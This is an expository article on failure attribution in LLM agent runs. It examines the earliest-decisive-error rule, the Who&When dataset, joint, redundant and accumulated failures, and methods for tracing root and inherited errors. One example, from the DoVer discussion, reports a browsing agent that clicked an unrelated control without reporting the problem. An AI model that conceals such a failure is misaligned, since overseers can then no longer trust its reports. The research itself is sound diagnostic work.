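# Credit assignment when several errors compound or accumulate across an agent's steps

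## Agent runs, errors and the earliest decisive step

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many decisions contributed to a single result. It arises for AI agents, programs that pursue a task through a long series of actions, when an attempt fails and someone has to explain why. The usual practice is to name one action out of what may be hundreds, the earliest whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. This works well when a failure has one cause, but many failures have several. Two errors may do harm only in combination, either of them may have been enough to cause the failure alone, or a long series of small losses may have made success impossible. In such cases, naming a single step can mislead people about what went wrong.

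### Agents, steps and runs

An agent here is a large language model together with the software around it, called a harness or scaffold. The harness supplies the model's inputs, executes its tool calls and returns the results. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and harness together, as Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026). The agent acts on an environment, such as a terminal, a web browser, a code repository or a database.

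A step is one turn of the agent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a thought (the model's reasoning), an action (the command or message it issues) and an observation (what the environment returns). A run, often called a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. Rahman and colleagues collected runs that averaged 28 steps for repairs to software repositories, 33 for terminal tasks and 10 for bioinformatics analyses, and the longest run had 200. Several agents may share a run. Most formal definitions assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so identifying a step also identifies the agent that took it.

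The outcome of a run is the final state of the environment, which can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

### Errors and failures

A run fails when its outcome does not meet the task's goal. A step is an error when it is wrong given what the agent knew at that point, whatever happens afterwards. For example, an agent that relies on a misprinted date in an otherwise trustworthy source has not made an error, even if the misprint causes the run to fail.

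Rahman and colleagues use a similar but stricter test. Their annotators counted a step as an error only if it committed the agent to something (reading a file does not count), was wrong on the evidence then available, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Taken literally, the last condition would rule out recovery, but they judge each step's correctness separately and allow a later step to offset an error. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

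Other data also show that errors occur in successful attempts, so an error's presence in a failed run does not show that it caused the failure. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) studied agents that gather and synthesise information, and found at least one annotated error in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. Some of the successful agents had repaired a mistake, and others had reached the right answer from an unsupported claim. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained an erroneous step, compared with 51.8% in the most error-prone of the competition-level sets.

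Some runs fail without an identifiable error, though this is rarer. In the deep-research figures, 2.7% of failed runs have no annotated error. Rahman and colleagues also found runs that failed without a single decisive mistake. They call these diffuse failures and exclude them from their analysis of first mistakes.

### One result, many steps

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. According to the survey, the problem is hard because feedback comes late, is noisy and gives little information about causes. The problem is acute for agents built on language models. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for these models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering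 set-up in which a run averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The grader typically returns only a pass or a fail at the end of the run.

People want to divide the verdict on a run among its steps for three reasons. A developer repairing the system needs to know where a change would help. An organisation that has assembled a system from several agents, perhaps maintained by different teams, wants to know which of them to hold responsible. Someone training the agent wants to discourage the harmful steps without discouraging the rest. A penalty applied to the whole run cannot do this. Zhang observes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. These purposes call for different answers. A repair requires only one effective place to intervene, and there may be several to choose from.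 Responsibility may have to be shared, and training requires a number for every step, including the good ones.

### When an error is decisive

In an invented example, three agents must find out how many years passed between the Harrow Street bridge's opening and its first closure for repairs.

1. A planning agent asks for the two years.
2. A browsing agent finds the city's page on the bridge and records the opening year, 1931.
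3. The browsing agent opens a table of repairs and copies the year 1964 from the row for Harrow Lane. The next row, for Harrow Street, gives 1958.
4. A calculating agent subtracts 1931 from 1964 and gets 33.
5. The planning agent submits 33. The right answer is 27.

Step 3 is the only error, since the table clearly showed which row belonged to which bridge and the calculating agent subtracted correctly from the numbers it had. Nobody outside the run sees anything wrong until step 5, and a reader who started there might suspect the arithmetic. If the browsing agent had copied 1958 instead, the calculating agent would have gotten 27 and the run would have succeeded.

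Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. They write a run as a sequence τ of states and actions, and let Z(τ) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A pair (i, t) stands for a mistake that agent i makes at step t. An intervention on that pair replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, keeps every earlier step as it was, and produces a modified run τ(i,t). The later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", a phrase that contains an assumption about how the run continues after the correction. The decisive-error indicator is then:

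Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0.

A mistake is a decisive error if correcting it turns the failed run into a success, in which case its indicator Δ equals 1. In the bridge example, the original run fails, so Z(τ) = 1. Correcting the browsing agent's mistake at step 3 makes the run succeed, which gives Z = 0 and therefore Δ(browsing agent, 3) = 1. The run contains no other mistakes.

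The definition does not guarantee a unique answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a run may contain several decisive errors. They collect all of them in a set C(τ) and select the pair with the smallest t:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair in C(τ) that comes earliest in the run.

If correcting either step 4 or step 9 would save a run, the earliest-step rule attributes the failure to step 4. Zhang and colleagues call the selected error the principal cause of the failure, but the indicator has the value 1 for both errors and so does not rank one above the other. They add the ranking by time as a convention to obtain a single answer.

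Some published figures give the first error rather than the earliest decisive one. Rahman and colleagues mark the first mistake in a run, and Zheng and colleagues mark the first wrong step in a solution, whether or not correcting it would change the result. The first error and the earliest decisive error differ whenever an agent recovers from an early mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use "decisive error" for the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure, and they warn that it need not be the first to appear. Their annotators identified it by reading complete runs of coding agents. In half of the 1,184 failed runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7, while the first outward sign of trouble appeared at a median of around step 16.

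### The Who&When dataset

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When to test whether models could find the pair (i\*, t\*) automatically. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of realistic research tasks for AI assistants. An algorithm called CaptainAgent generated 126 of the systems, each a small team of GPT-4o agents designed for one question. These contributed 126 runs of 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs, of 5 to 130 steps, came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team that includes agents for browsing the web and handling files.

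Three experts in AI agents labelled the runs. In the first round, each took a third of the runs, recorded one responsible agent, one step and a plain-language reason for each run, and set aside any label they doubted. Each expert was uncertain about 15 to 30% of their initial labels. In the second round, the three discussed the doubtful labels until they all agreed. In the third, each expert checked a colleague's work, and they relabelled runs where they found discrepancies. The labelling took the experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, about 84 in total, or some 27 minutes per run. Part of the work was tedious because an annotator had to visit a website to decide whether a browsing agent had missed a fact or the site had never contained it.

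When a run has several errors, the instructions to annotators can lead to a different step from the formula. If more than one agent had made a mistake, annotators had to choose the agent with the most serious one, and then a step by that agent. Suppose a browsing agent makes a small decisive error at step 3 and a calculating agent makes a gross one, also decisive, at step 8. The formula returns step 3, but an annotator following the instructions could well choose step 8. Zhang and colleagues concede that judgements of severity can be subtle and even subjective. Annotators also had to name one agent when none had made an obvious mistake, so every run in the dataset attributes the failure to an agent, even if none was clearly responsible. The experts judged from the logs, and the labelling procedure did not include running the corrected versions to see whether they succeeded, so individual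 labels are open to dispute.

### Why researchers adopted the rule

The preference for marking the earliest error is older than research on agent failures. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled the steps of a model's mathematical solutions, and in the project's second phase they stopped at the first bad step. Zheng and colleagues gave a reason to stop at the first error, which is that correctness becomes ambiguous only after it. If a solution wrongly derives x = 2 instead of x = 3, the later algebra may be valid but use the wrong number, so it is hard to say whether those steps are correct. This argument supports marking the first error in a chain of deductions, but it is weaker for agents, because they can return to a source, run a test or discard an earlier result, and their later steps may have nothing to do with the first error.

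The rule is attractive for debugging because it gives a developer one place to begin. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adopted it in *AgenTracer*, a system that labels failed runs automatically, because they argued that targeted repair requires separating the pivotal error from minor deviations. Choosing the earliest candidate is sensible here because correcting it can prevent later errors, while correcting only a later step leaves the earlier fault in place for the next run. Rahman and colleagues focus on the first mistake. They argue that it decides the run, partly on the evidence that agents recovered from it in fewer than a third of cases. The low recovery rate shows that a first mistake is a bad sign, but not that it was enough to cause the failure by itself, because the failed runs may have contained further errors that were just as necessary.

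Labelling one step per run also makes scoring simpler, because an evaluator can compare the predicted step number with the recorded one and report the share of exact matches. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this measure, called step accuracy, along with agent accuracy, which is the share of runs in which the predicted step belongs to the right agent. If the label were a set of steps, or percentages of responsibility, the evaluator would first have to decide how much credit to give a partly correct answer. Annotators can also agree on a single step reasonably often. In work by Rahman and colleagues, two independent annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the location of the first mistake, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

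The rule also gives a search a stopping point, which saves a lot of reading on long runs. In one method that Zhang and colleagues tested, a model judges the steps of the log in order and stops at the first error it finds. It rereads everything so far at each step, so the total amount it reads grows with the square of the number of steps judged. If it stops at step 10 of a 100-step run, it has read the equivalent of 55 steps, compared with 5,050 if it had continued to the end.

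By late 2026, researchers using the benchmark had adopted its earliest-step rule as a standard. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the definition of a decisive error, notes that several steps may satisfy it, and chooses the earliest because the benchmark's annotation protocol does. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, that most attribution methods still assume a single cause with a single effect, although the agent-and-step format could be extended to several causes.

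To label a naturally failed run, Zhang, Wang and colleagues have an analysing model propose a corrected action for each step in turn, starting from the first, and rerun the system from that point after each correction. They stop as soon as a rerun succeeds, which shortens the search but leaves later steps untested. The label therefore names one agent and one step, whether the run contained one decisive error or four.

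## Where the earliest-step rule works and where it fails

The earliest-step rule is useful when one error leads to the rest. When the errors in a run combine in other ways, the rule can leave out part of the cause, give no answer, or select a step that did little harm. Its answer also depends on an assumption about how the run continues after a step is corrected.

### One error that leads to the rest

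Suppose a coding agent has to make a failing test pass. At step 4 it reads a configuration file that lists version 1 of a library, but it plans its repair for version 2. At step 6 it calls a function that exists only in version 2 and gets an error message that the function does not exist. At steps 7 and 8 it calls the same function anyway, with different arguments. At step 9 it gives up and submits the code unrepaired.

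The misreading at step 4 is a root error, and the useless calls are inherited errors, because an agent that had read the version correctly would have had no reason to make them. The agent might have saved this run either by reading the version correctly at step 4 or by heeding the message at step 7. The earliest-step rule selects step 4, which is the right choice here because correcting the misreading also removes the later errors.

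*SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed search agents, assumes this structure. It instructs the judging model to mark the earliest decisive error, described as the point where the path to failure becomes established and later errors are mostly continuations of it. This works well for the coding agent, but the model has no way to report a second error that arose independently.

Short arithmetic problems come close to the pattern the rule assumes, in which one wrong step causes the failure. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced one step of a failed run at a time and worked out what would follow. They repaired 52.4% of the failed runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and explain that such failures typically come from one step that was miscalculated or wrongly carried forward. On SealQA Hard, where agents must search the web, they repaired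 only 21.9%, because many agents had never retrieved the information they needed. In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps allowed a successful correction. This supports the rule for runs that a single correction can save, but provides little evidence about the rest. The GSM8K result also depends partly on a model's judgement, because a model predicted the outcome of each corrected run.

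### Two errors that do harm only together

Suppose a company's payments agent pays an invoice only if a purchasing agent and an accounts agent have both approved it. A supplier sends the same invoice twice. At step 2, the purchasing agent overlooks the matching invoice number in its records and approves the second copy. At step 5, the accounts agent overlooks an identical payment from the week before and also approves the second copy, so the company pays twice.

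This is a joint-cause failure. Correcting either approval would have stopped the payment, so both errors are decisive. The earliest-step rule selects the purchasing agent's error because it came first. If the accounts agent had gone first, the rule would have selected its error instead, even though both agents would have made the same mistakes. A company that acts on the attribution will improve its purchasing checks but keep an accounts agent that approves duplicates.

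Measuring the effect of each error does not remove the difficulty, because the result depends on how the investigator treats the other error, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*. If the accounts agent's wrong approval stays in place, correcting the purchasing agent lowers the chance of a double payment from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Correcting the accounts agent while the purchasing agent's error stays in place also has an effect of 1, so the two effects add up to 2 for a single failure. If the accounts agent instead decides afresh, the purchasing agent's error looks almost irrelevant. For example, if the accounts agent misses only one duplicate in ten, correcting the purchasing agent lowers the chance of a double payment from 0.1 to 0.

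Systems that attempt a task several times can fail in the same way. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run from the Who&When dataset in which the agents made four attempts, each with a new plan. They tried to find a web page by scrolling in the first attempt and used a calendar in the second, and each attempt had its own possible points of error. The run failed only because every attempt failed, so correcting any one of them might have been enough. Two agents were at fault in the second attempt. The coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

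Ma and colleagues conclude that attribution to a single step is "often ill-posed". They reviewed 29 of the dataset's labelled runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, nine of which contained several attempts. Their argument is strongest for those nine. In seven of the uncertain runs, they found no clear error at the labelled step, a labelling problem that no rule for choosing among errors would fix.

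### Two errors that are each enough

Suppose an agent submitting a grant application through an online portal enters the wrong registration number at step 3 and attaches an expired certificate at step 7. The portal rejects any application with either fault, so correcting only the number or only the certificate would still lead to rejection.

In this redundant-cause failure, the agent made two obvious errors, each enough to make the task fail. Neither passes the test for a decisive error, so C(τ) is empty and the formula identifies no cause.

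Several definitions avoid this result by excluding errors that are later corrected. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) attribute a failure to the first error from which the agents do not recover. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robotic agents carry out laboratory experiments, uses the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. When there are two causes, it uses the earlier one that is enough by itself to make the run fail. For the grant application, that is the wrong registration number. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a developer who receives only this label will fix the number and see the next application rejected because of the certificate.

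The point of no return can come later than the earliest decisive error. In the double payment, the earliest decisive error is the purchasing agent's at step 2, but the point of no return is the accounts agent's approval at step 5, because the company could still have avoided the loss until then. Some work uses both ideas. *CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes decisive errors as ones that make success impossible once an agent has committed them, but its formula tests whether a correction would have brought success. The wrong registration number in the grant application fits the description, but it does not meet the formula's condition if nothing else in the run changes.

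### Opposite uses of "AND"

Papers on these structures use "AND" in opposite senses. Shah uses "AND-failure" for a run that fails only if both errors occur, which is a joint-cause failure like the double payment. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use "Joint-AND" for a run that succeeds only with both repairs, which is a redundant-cause failure like the grant application. They call a joint-cause failure "Alternative-OR" because either repair is enough.

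Both usages are logically sound. If a run fails when errors A *and* B both occur, it succeeds when A *or* B is absent, so "and" becomes "or" when the description moves from failure to success. A reader who misses the difference will draw the wrong practical conclusion, because correcting a single error makes the run succeed in only one of the two structures.

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They built a four-agent team for arithmetic problems, with a planner, two solvers and an agent that combined the solvers' results. They then altered the number that one or both solvers sent, restored the original messages and reran the last agent. Restoring one message at a time identified the correct set of repairs in every case with a single fault and every case where either repair was enough, but in none of the cases that needed both. The faults were artificial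 and the pilot had only eight cases of each type, but a larger sample would not change the result for cases that needed both repairs, because a search that tries one correction at a time cannot find a repair that needs two.

### Many small losses

An agent has 40 steps to fix three bugs, and the necessary work takes 32. It also rereads a file, repeats a search, runs the full set of tests when one would do, and makes three similar detours. Each of the six detours wastes two steps. The agent would need 44 steps to finish, so it reaches the limit with the third bug unfixed.

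No single detour caused this accumulated failure. If the agent had made only one, it would have finished with six steps to spare. Correcting one of the six would not have prevented the failure, since the agent would still have needed 42 steps. As with the grant application, the set of decisive errors is empty, this time because each detour did little harm by itself, whereas either mistake on the grant form was enough to cause failure.

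A diagnostic method's thresholds can also make it overlook such losses. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats a resolved error as relevant to the failure if resolving it used more than half of the run. This rule catches one long detour but misses six short ones that together take up 12 of 40 steps. Such failures are not rare. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs went wrong gradually, with no turning point.

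Accumulation differs from the spread of one error. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of failures in long tasks, uses the term "history error accumulation" for small early mistakes that persist in an agent's working material and increasingly distort what follows. One of its examples is a missing filter in a database query, which can affect every later table and conclusion. Restoring the filter may be enough to undo all the damage. If so, the run has a single root error, and the earliest-step rule handles it well. The six detours, by contrast, had no common origin, and a developer would have to deal with at least two of them separately.

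### An early error that the agent repaired

Barke and colleagues re-examined a Who&When run in which a team of agents had to find information in research papers. Early in the run, the browsing agent could not access the documents, and the dataset attributes the failure to that problem, at step 3. The coordinating agent then passed the work to a file-handling agent, which downloaded a paper. Barke and colleagues instead attribute the failure to step 33, where the file-handling agent tried to open the paper from a nonexistent location and the team never recovered.

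Their label is more useful for explaining why the run ended as it did, but it does not show that step 3 was irrelevant. The file-handling agent received the task only because the browsing agent had failed. If the browsing agent had opened the document at step 3, the team might have avoided the later error. A repaired error can still matter if the repair puts the run on a worse path or uses up time that the agent needs later.

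Many early errors have no such effect. Qi and colleagues examined the errors in 50 failed runs that the original labels had not selected as critical, and found that agents had later repaired 61.9% of them. They therefore reject always choosing the earliest candidate. In their method, an early error that took a lot of effort to resolve should outrank a later one only if the lost effort plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the later error. The condition is sensible, but it replaces a comparison of step numbers with a judgement about what the agent would have done without that lost effort, and they leave this judgement to a language model.

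### What happens after the correction

Deciding whether a correction would have saved a run requires an assumption about the steps that follow. Published definitions use three different rules for how the run continues after the correction.

- **Later steps stay as they were.** Yu and colleagues write the corrected run as the original run with one step replaced. Taken word for word, this would defeat even the correction in the Harrow Street example, because the calculating agent would go on subtracting from 1964. In a workable version, each later step uses the corrected information but keeps any error of its own. The arithmetic experiment by Li and colleagues works in this way, since an altered message stays altered unless they restore it.
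- **Later steps are sampled again.** Zhang and colleagues use this rule in AgenTracer's reruns, so the agents may repeat their later errors, avoid them or make new ones.
- **Later steps are all correct.** Qi and colleagues assume that the rest of the run will "unfold correctly". The phrase "to ensure correctness" in the Who&When definition by Zhang and colleagues points the same way.

Read literally, the Who&When wording means that the earliest-step rule always selects the first mistake in a failed run, as long as the task can be done at all. Every step before that mistake is correct, so correcting it and every later step would produce a run without mistakes, which would succeed. The first mistake is therefore always decisive, and always the earliest decisive one.

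Suppose an agent misspells a search term at step 1, gets no results, and corrects the spelling at step 2. At step 20 it deletes the file it was supposed to edit. If we read the earliest-step rule literally, we blame the misspelling for the failure. The correction test then has no effect on which step we blame, and "earliest decisive error" just means "first mistake".

Zhang and colleagues are unlikely to have intended this, since they state that not every mistake leads to failure. They may have meant that later actions change only as much as the correction requires, as when the calculating agent subtracts from 1958 instead of 1964. The deletion at step 20 would then remain, so the spelling mistake would not count as decisive. But that is a different continuation rule, and it is unclear from their wording which one applies.

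### The cost-estimate run

A numerical example shows how far the three rules can diverge. An agent estimates the cost of refitting an office, pricing the furniture at step 1, the wiring at step 2, the flooring at step 3 and the labour at step 4. It has accurate price lists but misreads each of them, and overestimates the four items by 1, 2, 3 and 3 thousand euros. No misreading leads to another, and the agent never goes back to an earlier item. The answer passes if the total error is at most 5 thousand euros. The total error is 9 thousand euros, so the run fails.

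The table shows the result of correcting one step under each continuation rule. In the last column, each later error recurs independently with probability 0.5.

| Step corrected | Its error (thousand euros) | Total error, later steps unchanged | Total error, later steps all correct | Chance of success, later steps sampled again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 (fails) | 0 (passes) | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 (fails) | 1 (passes) | 0.75 |
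| 3 | 3 | 6 (fails) | 3 (passes) | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 (fails) | 6 (fails) | 0 |

If the later steps stay as they were, no single correction brings the total down to 5, though some pairs of corrections do. The run therefore has no decisive error, so the earliest-step rule gives no answer.

If the later steps are all correct, then steps 1, 2 and 3 are decisive. Step 4 is not, because the first three errors already add up to 6 thousand euros. The rule selects step 1 only because it comes first, even though its error is the smallest, at 1 thousand of the 9 thousand euros. If the agent had made the same errors in reverse order, the rule would have selected one of the two largest.

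Resampling the steps after a correction gives a probability of success. After a correction at step 1, the later errors of 2, 3 and 3 may each recur, giving eight equally likely combinations. Six of them add up to 5 or less, so the chance of success is 6/8, or 0.75. After a correction at step 2, the error of 1 remains and the run fails only if both errors of 3 recur, so the chance is again 0.75. After a correction at step 3, the first two errors add up to 3 and the run succeeds only if the last error does not recur, so the chance is 0.5. After a correction at step 4, the chance is 0 because the first three errors already add up to 6.

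To choose a step from these probabilities, someone has to decide how often a corrected run must succeed. With one rerun per step, AgenTracer, which stops at the first success, would attribute this failure to step 1 in 75% of searches, to step 2 in about 19% and to step 3 in about 3%, and would find no step in the remaining 3%. Repeated searches of the same log could therefore produce different labels. Bonagiri and colleagues try three corrections for each step and give the step a full score if any of them succeeds. With the probabilities in the table, steps 1 and 2 would each pass about 98% of the time and step 3 about 88%, so the method would usually give all three the full score.

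Sampling again also favours early steps because it gives every later step a second chance. If the error at step 1 stayed and only steps 2 to 4 ran again, the estimate would still pass half the time, so much of the 0.75 for step 1 comes from the fresh attempt at the other items and not from the correction. Shah identified this problem and proposed selecting the latest step at which a new decision still has a measurable chance of saving the run. In the cost-estimate run that is step 3, which is also the point of no return, since the total error there rises from 3 to 6. Given the same reruns, the earliest-step rule can therefore select the first step that could have saved the run while Shah's rule selects the last.

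### When the earliest step is the right one to name

The best defence of the rule is that correcting an early error prevents the errors that follow from it, and that those inherited errors do not deserve separate blame. Wrong steps tend to follow one another. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents working in a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If most of those later errors are continuations of earlier ones, a single step number is more useful to a developer than a list of twenty faults with the same origin.

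The figures are consistent with later errors being inherited from the first, but do not establish it. Wrong steps would also cluster if the agent had reached a part of the task it could not do, and correcting the first error would then leave the others in place. Showing that the errors are inherited would require correcting the first and seeing whether the rest disappear.

The claim about blame also needs qualifying, because a later error can reveal a separate weakness even if an earlier error led to it. The coding agent repeated its calls at steps 7 and 8 despite an error message that the function did not exist. Those calls do little to explain why this run failed, since they would not have happened without the misreading at step 4. But if a developer fixes only the misreading, the agent will still ignore error messages, which will matter again when a call fails for another reason.

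The defence therefore holds when the later errors depended on the first one and no independent error would have caused the failure by itself. The coding agent's run meets both conditions. The double payment does not meet the first, because the accounts agent made its own mistake from its own records. The cost-estimate run does not meet it either, because a correct furniture price would not have improved the agent's reading of the other price lists. In such cases, an early correction appears to prevent the later errors only because the continuation rule removes them or gives the agent another chance to avoid them.

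One response is to keep a single label but not choose it by time. *DeFA* (2026) maps how errors spread through a run, then uses a model to judge which steps, if corrected, could have turned failure into success. If several qualify, the model compares how directly each one explains the failure and how good the evidence is. In one example, where the chain runs from step 12 to 16 to 19, it selects step 16, which matches the benchmark's label. This method can avoid blaming a trivial first mistake, but in the double payment case it would still have to choose between two agents whose errors were equally necessary.

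In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts each mark every step they considered a cause of failure, instead of choosing a single step. The experts disagreed about the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. Some of these disagreements were about whether a step was an error at all, which no rule for choosing among errors can resolve. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first and counted their decision to write code as an error, while another analyst found that decision acceptable.

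## Finding every error and separating new ones from inherited ones

To attribute a failure to more than one step, an investigator must first list the errors in the run and record which ones led to others. The investigator starts by setting aside failures of the software around the agents, then judges every step on the evidence available at the time, links each step to the earlier results it used, and marks each error as root or inherited. The errors on the finished list are candidate causes, and it takes further work to find out which corrections would have saved the run.

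### Failures of the surrounding software

A run can fail because a model provider's server rejects a request or because a container lacks a file the task needs. No agent made a wrong choice in these cases, so blaming an agent's step would lead the developer to look for the problem in the wrong place.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) discovered by accident, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, that the Who&When dataset contains many runs of this kind. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the run crashed. In 25 of the 26, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset nevertheless attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator, usually the one browsing the web. The crash count comes from a text search of the raw logs, so it does not depend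 on anyone's judgement.

A crash does not rule out agent errors, because the browsing agent may have made a mistake earlier and the team might have failed anyway. The list of errors should include both the software fault and any agent errors. Statistics about agents should exclude the run unless it also fails when repeated without the fault.

Researchers who build large datasets usually remove such runs at the start. Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs and dropped 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure and harness problems. For *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) started with 7,936 coding-agent runs and removed 1,425 that had timed out, 402 with incomplete records and 825 with misconfigured containers or corrupted task files. Removing the timed-out runs is the most questionable of these choices. An agent may run out of time because it made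 many small detours, so this filter probably discards some accumulated failures.

Outside faults can also affect single steps. Li, Yao and colleagues told their annotators to count a failed installation as an error only if the agent had chosen an avoidable path. A network failure during a sensible command did not count as the agent's error.

### Judging every step

Qi and colleagues list an error only if the investigator can quote both the agent's wrong commitment and the passage it contradicts, which may come from the task, an earlier result or the same step. For example, if an agent with a limit of 200 euros books a room for 240, the investigator quotes the limit and the booking. This rule makes labels easy to check, but it can miss omissions, because an agent that forgets a precaution may leave nothing to quote.

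Knowing the right answer helps an annotator notice mistakes, but it also makes a reasonable guess that turned out badly look careless. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, forbids annotators to justify a label by working backwards from the right answer. Hindsight is hard to keep out of labels for agent runs, because annotators often have the answer in front of them. Li, Yao and colleagues' annotators had the reference solution and traced each failure back from the failing test. For the bioinformatics runs, Rahman and colleagues showed annotators the correct answer and a model's suggestions beside the log, and told them to verify each step for themselves.

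One error can show up in several steps. If the agent ignores the 200-euro limit in its plan, its booking and its final check, Qi and colleagues count one error, because all three contradict the same instruction. Annotators also need a fixed rule for where to place a label. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent kept calling a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The model caused the fault every time, but the annotators had marked the tool's record at steps 4 and 5 and the model's record at steps 6 and 7. Anyone counting errors by component would wrongly blame the tool for half of them.

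The definition of an error also determines which steps are left off the list. Rahman and colleagues define errors in a way that excludes reading a file, however often the agent rereads it. Several of the detours in the run with three bugs and six detours would therefore not be listed. Li, Yao and colleagues give annotators a separate label for exploration that repeats earlier work or leads nowhere. In their data, ineffective steps of all kinds made up 40% of the steps in unsolved runs and 22% in solved ones. An investigator who suspects an accumulated failure needs a label like this, even though no single wasted step would count as a mistake.

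### Linking each step to what it used

A list of errors is more useful if it shows how the errors depend on one another. *DeFA* builds these links in two passes. In the first, a language model works out the log's conventions, such as how a tool's reply follows a request, and a program uses them to connect requests with results and delegated tasks with their execution. In the second, the model looks for steps that used earlier content, such as a calculation that took a number from a retrieved page. If the log is long, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

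In one Who&When run, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A browsing agent retrieved a ranking table at step 12, an assistant agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the count appeared at step 19. The table listed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking, with *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. The assistant put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead and counted five shared films, when the correct count was six.

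DeFA links the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The chain alone does not locate the error, because it would look the same if the browsing agent had retrieved a faulty table. The investigator has to check what each step passed to the next. The table from step 12 was correct, so the assistant had everything it needed at step 16, the step that DeFA and the annotators selected. The wrong count first appeared there, and step 19 passed it on.

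The links help a model choose among candidates. With one language model, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7% of Who&When runs. Removing the links from the final judgement, while keeping the same candidate steps and evidence, lowered accuracy to 40.2%. DeFA was only 17.2% accurate on runs of 33 to 130 steps. In about one run in six, the candidates did not include the labelled step. DeFA infers its links from the log, so it can overlook an error when it misses a link.

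Some dependencies between steps never appear in the text of a log. Zhao and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong place, and the first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. The steps in between depended on step 2 because the agent was still in the wrong folder, even if none of them quoted anything from it. An investigator must therefore also track what each step changed in the environment.

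*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* traces backwards from the failed final step through everything that step used, then forwards to mark where each deviation began, changed or ended. It extracts loops separately, because agents can keep pursuing an unresolved goal without passing a wrong value from one step to the next.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, look for links between kinds of error across many runs. For two kinds, A and B, they calculate:

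- precedence = the share of runs containing both in which A came first
- probability raising = P(B, given A) − P(B, given no A)
- weight = √(precedence × probability raising)

Suppose error A is misreading a tool's output and error B is skipping a final check. In 100 failed runs, A occurs in 40. B occurs in 20 of those 40 and in 12 of the other 60, so probability raising is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If A came first in 16 of the 20 runs with both errors, precedence is 0.8 and the weight is √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.49.

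This weight shows that A and B tend to occur together, with A first, but that could happen without A causing B if difficult tasks produced both. Hou and colleagues therefore test some of the links by rewriting the step to remove A, letting the agent continue, and checking whether B disappears. They use both tested and untested links to search for errors, but recommend only the tested ones for explaining a failure. The test holds every tool's output at its original value, so it captures effects that pass through the agent's reasoning and misses those that pass through the environment. For example, if the agent corrected a misspelled search term, it would still receive the old results.

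### Marking errors as root or inherited

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, treat an error as new if the step received valid inputs and produced a wrong output. If an earlier deviation explains the wrong output, they trace the data back to the step that first turned a valid input into a wrong result.

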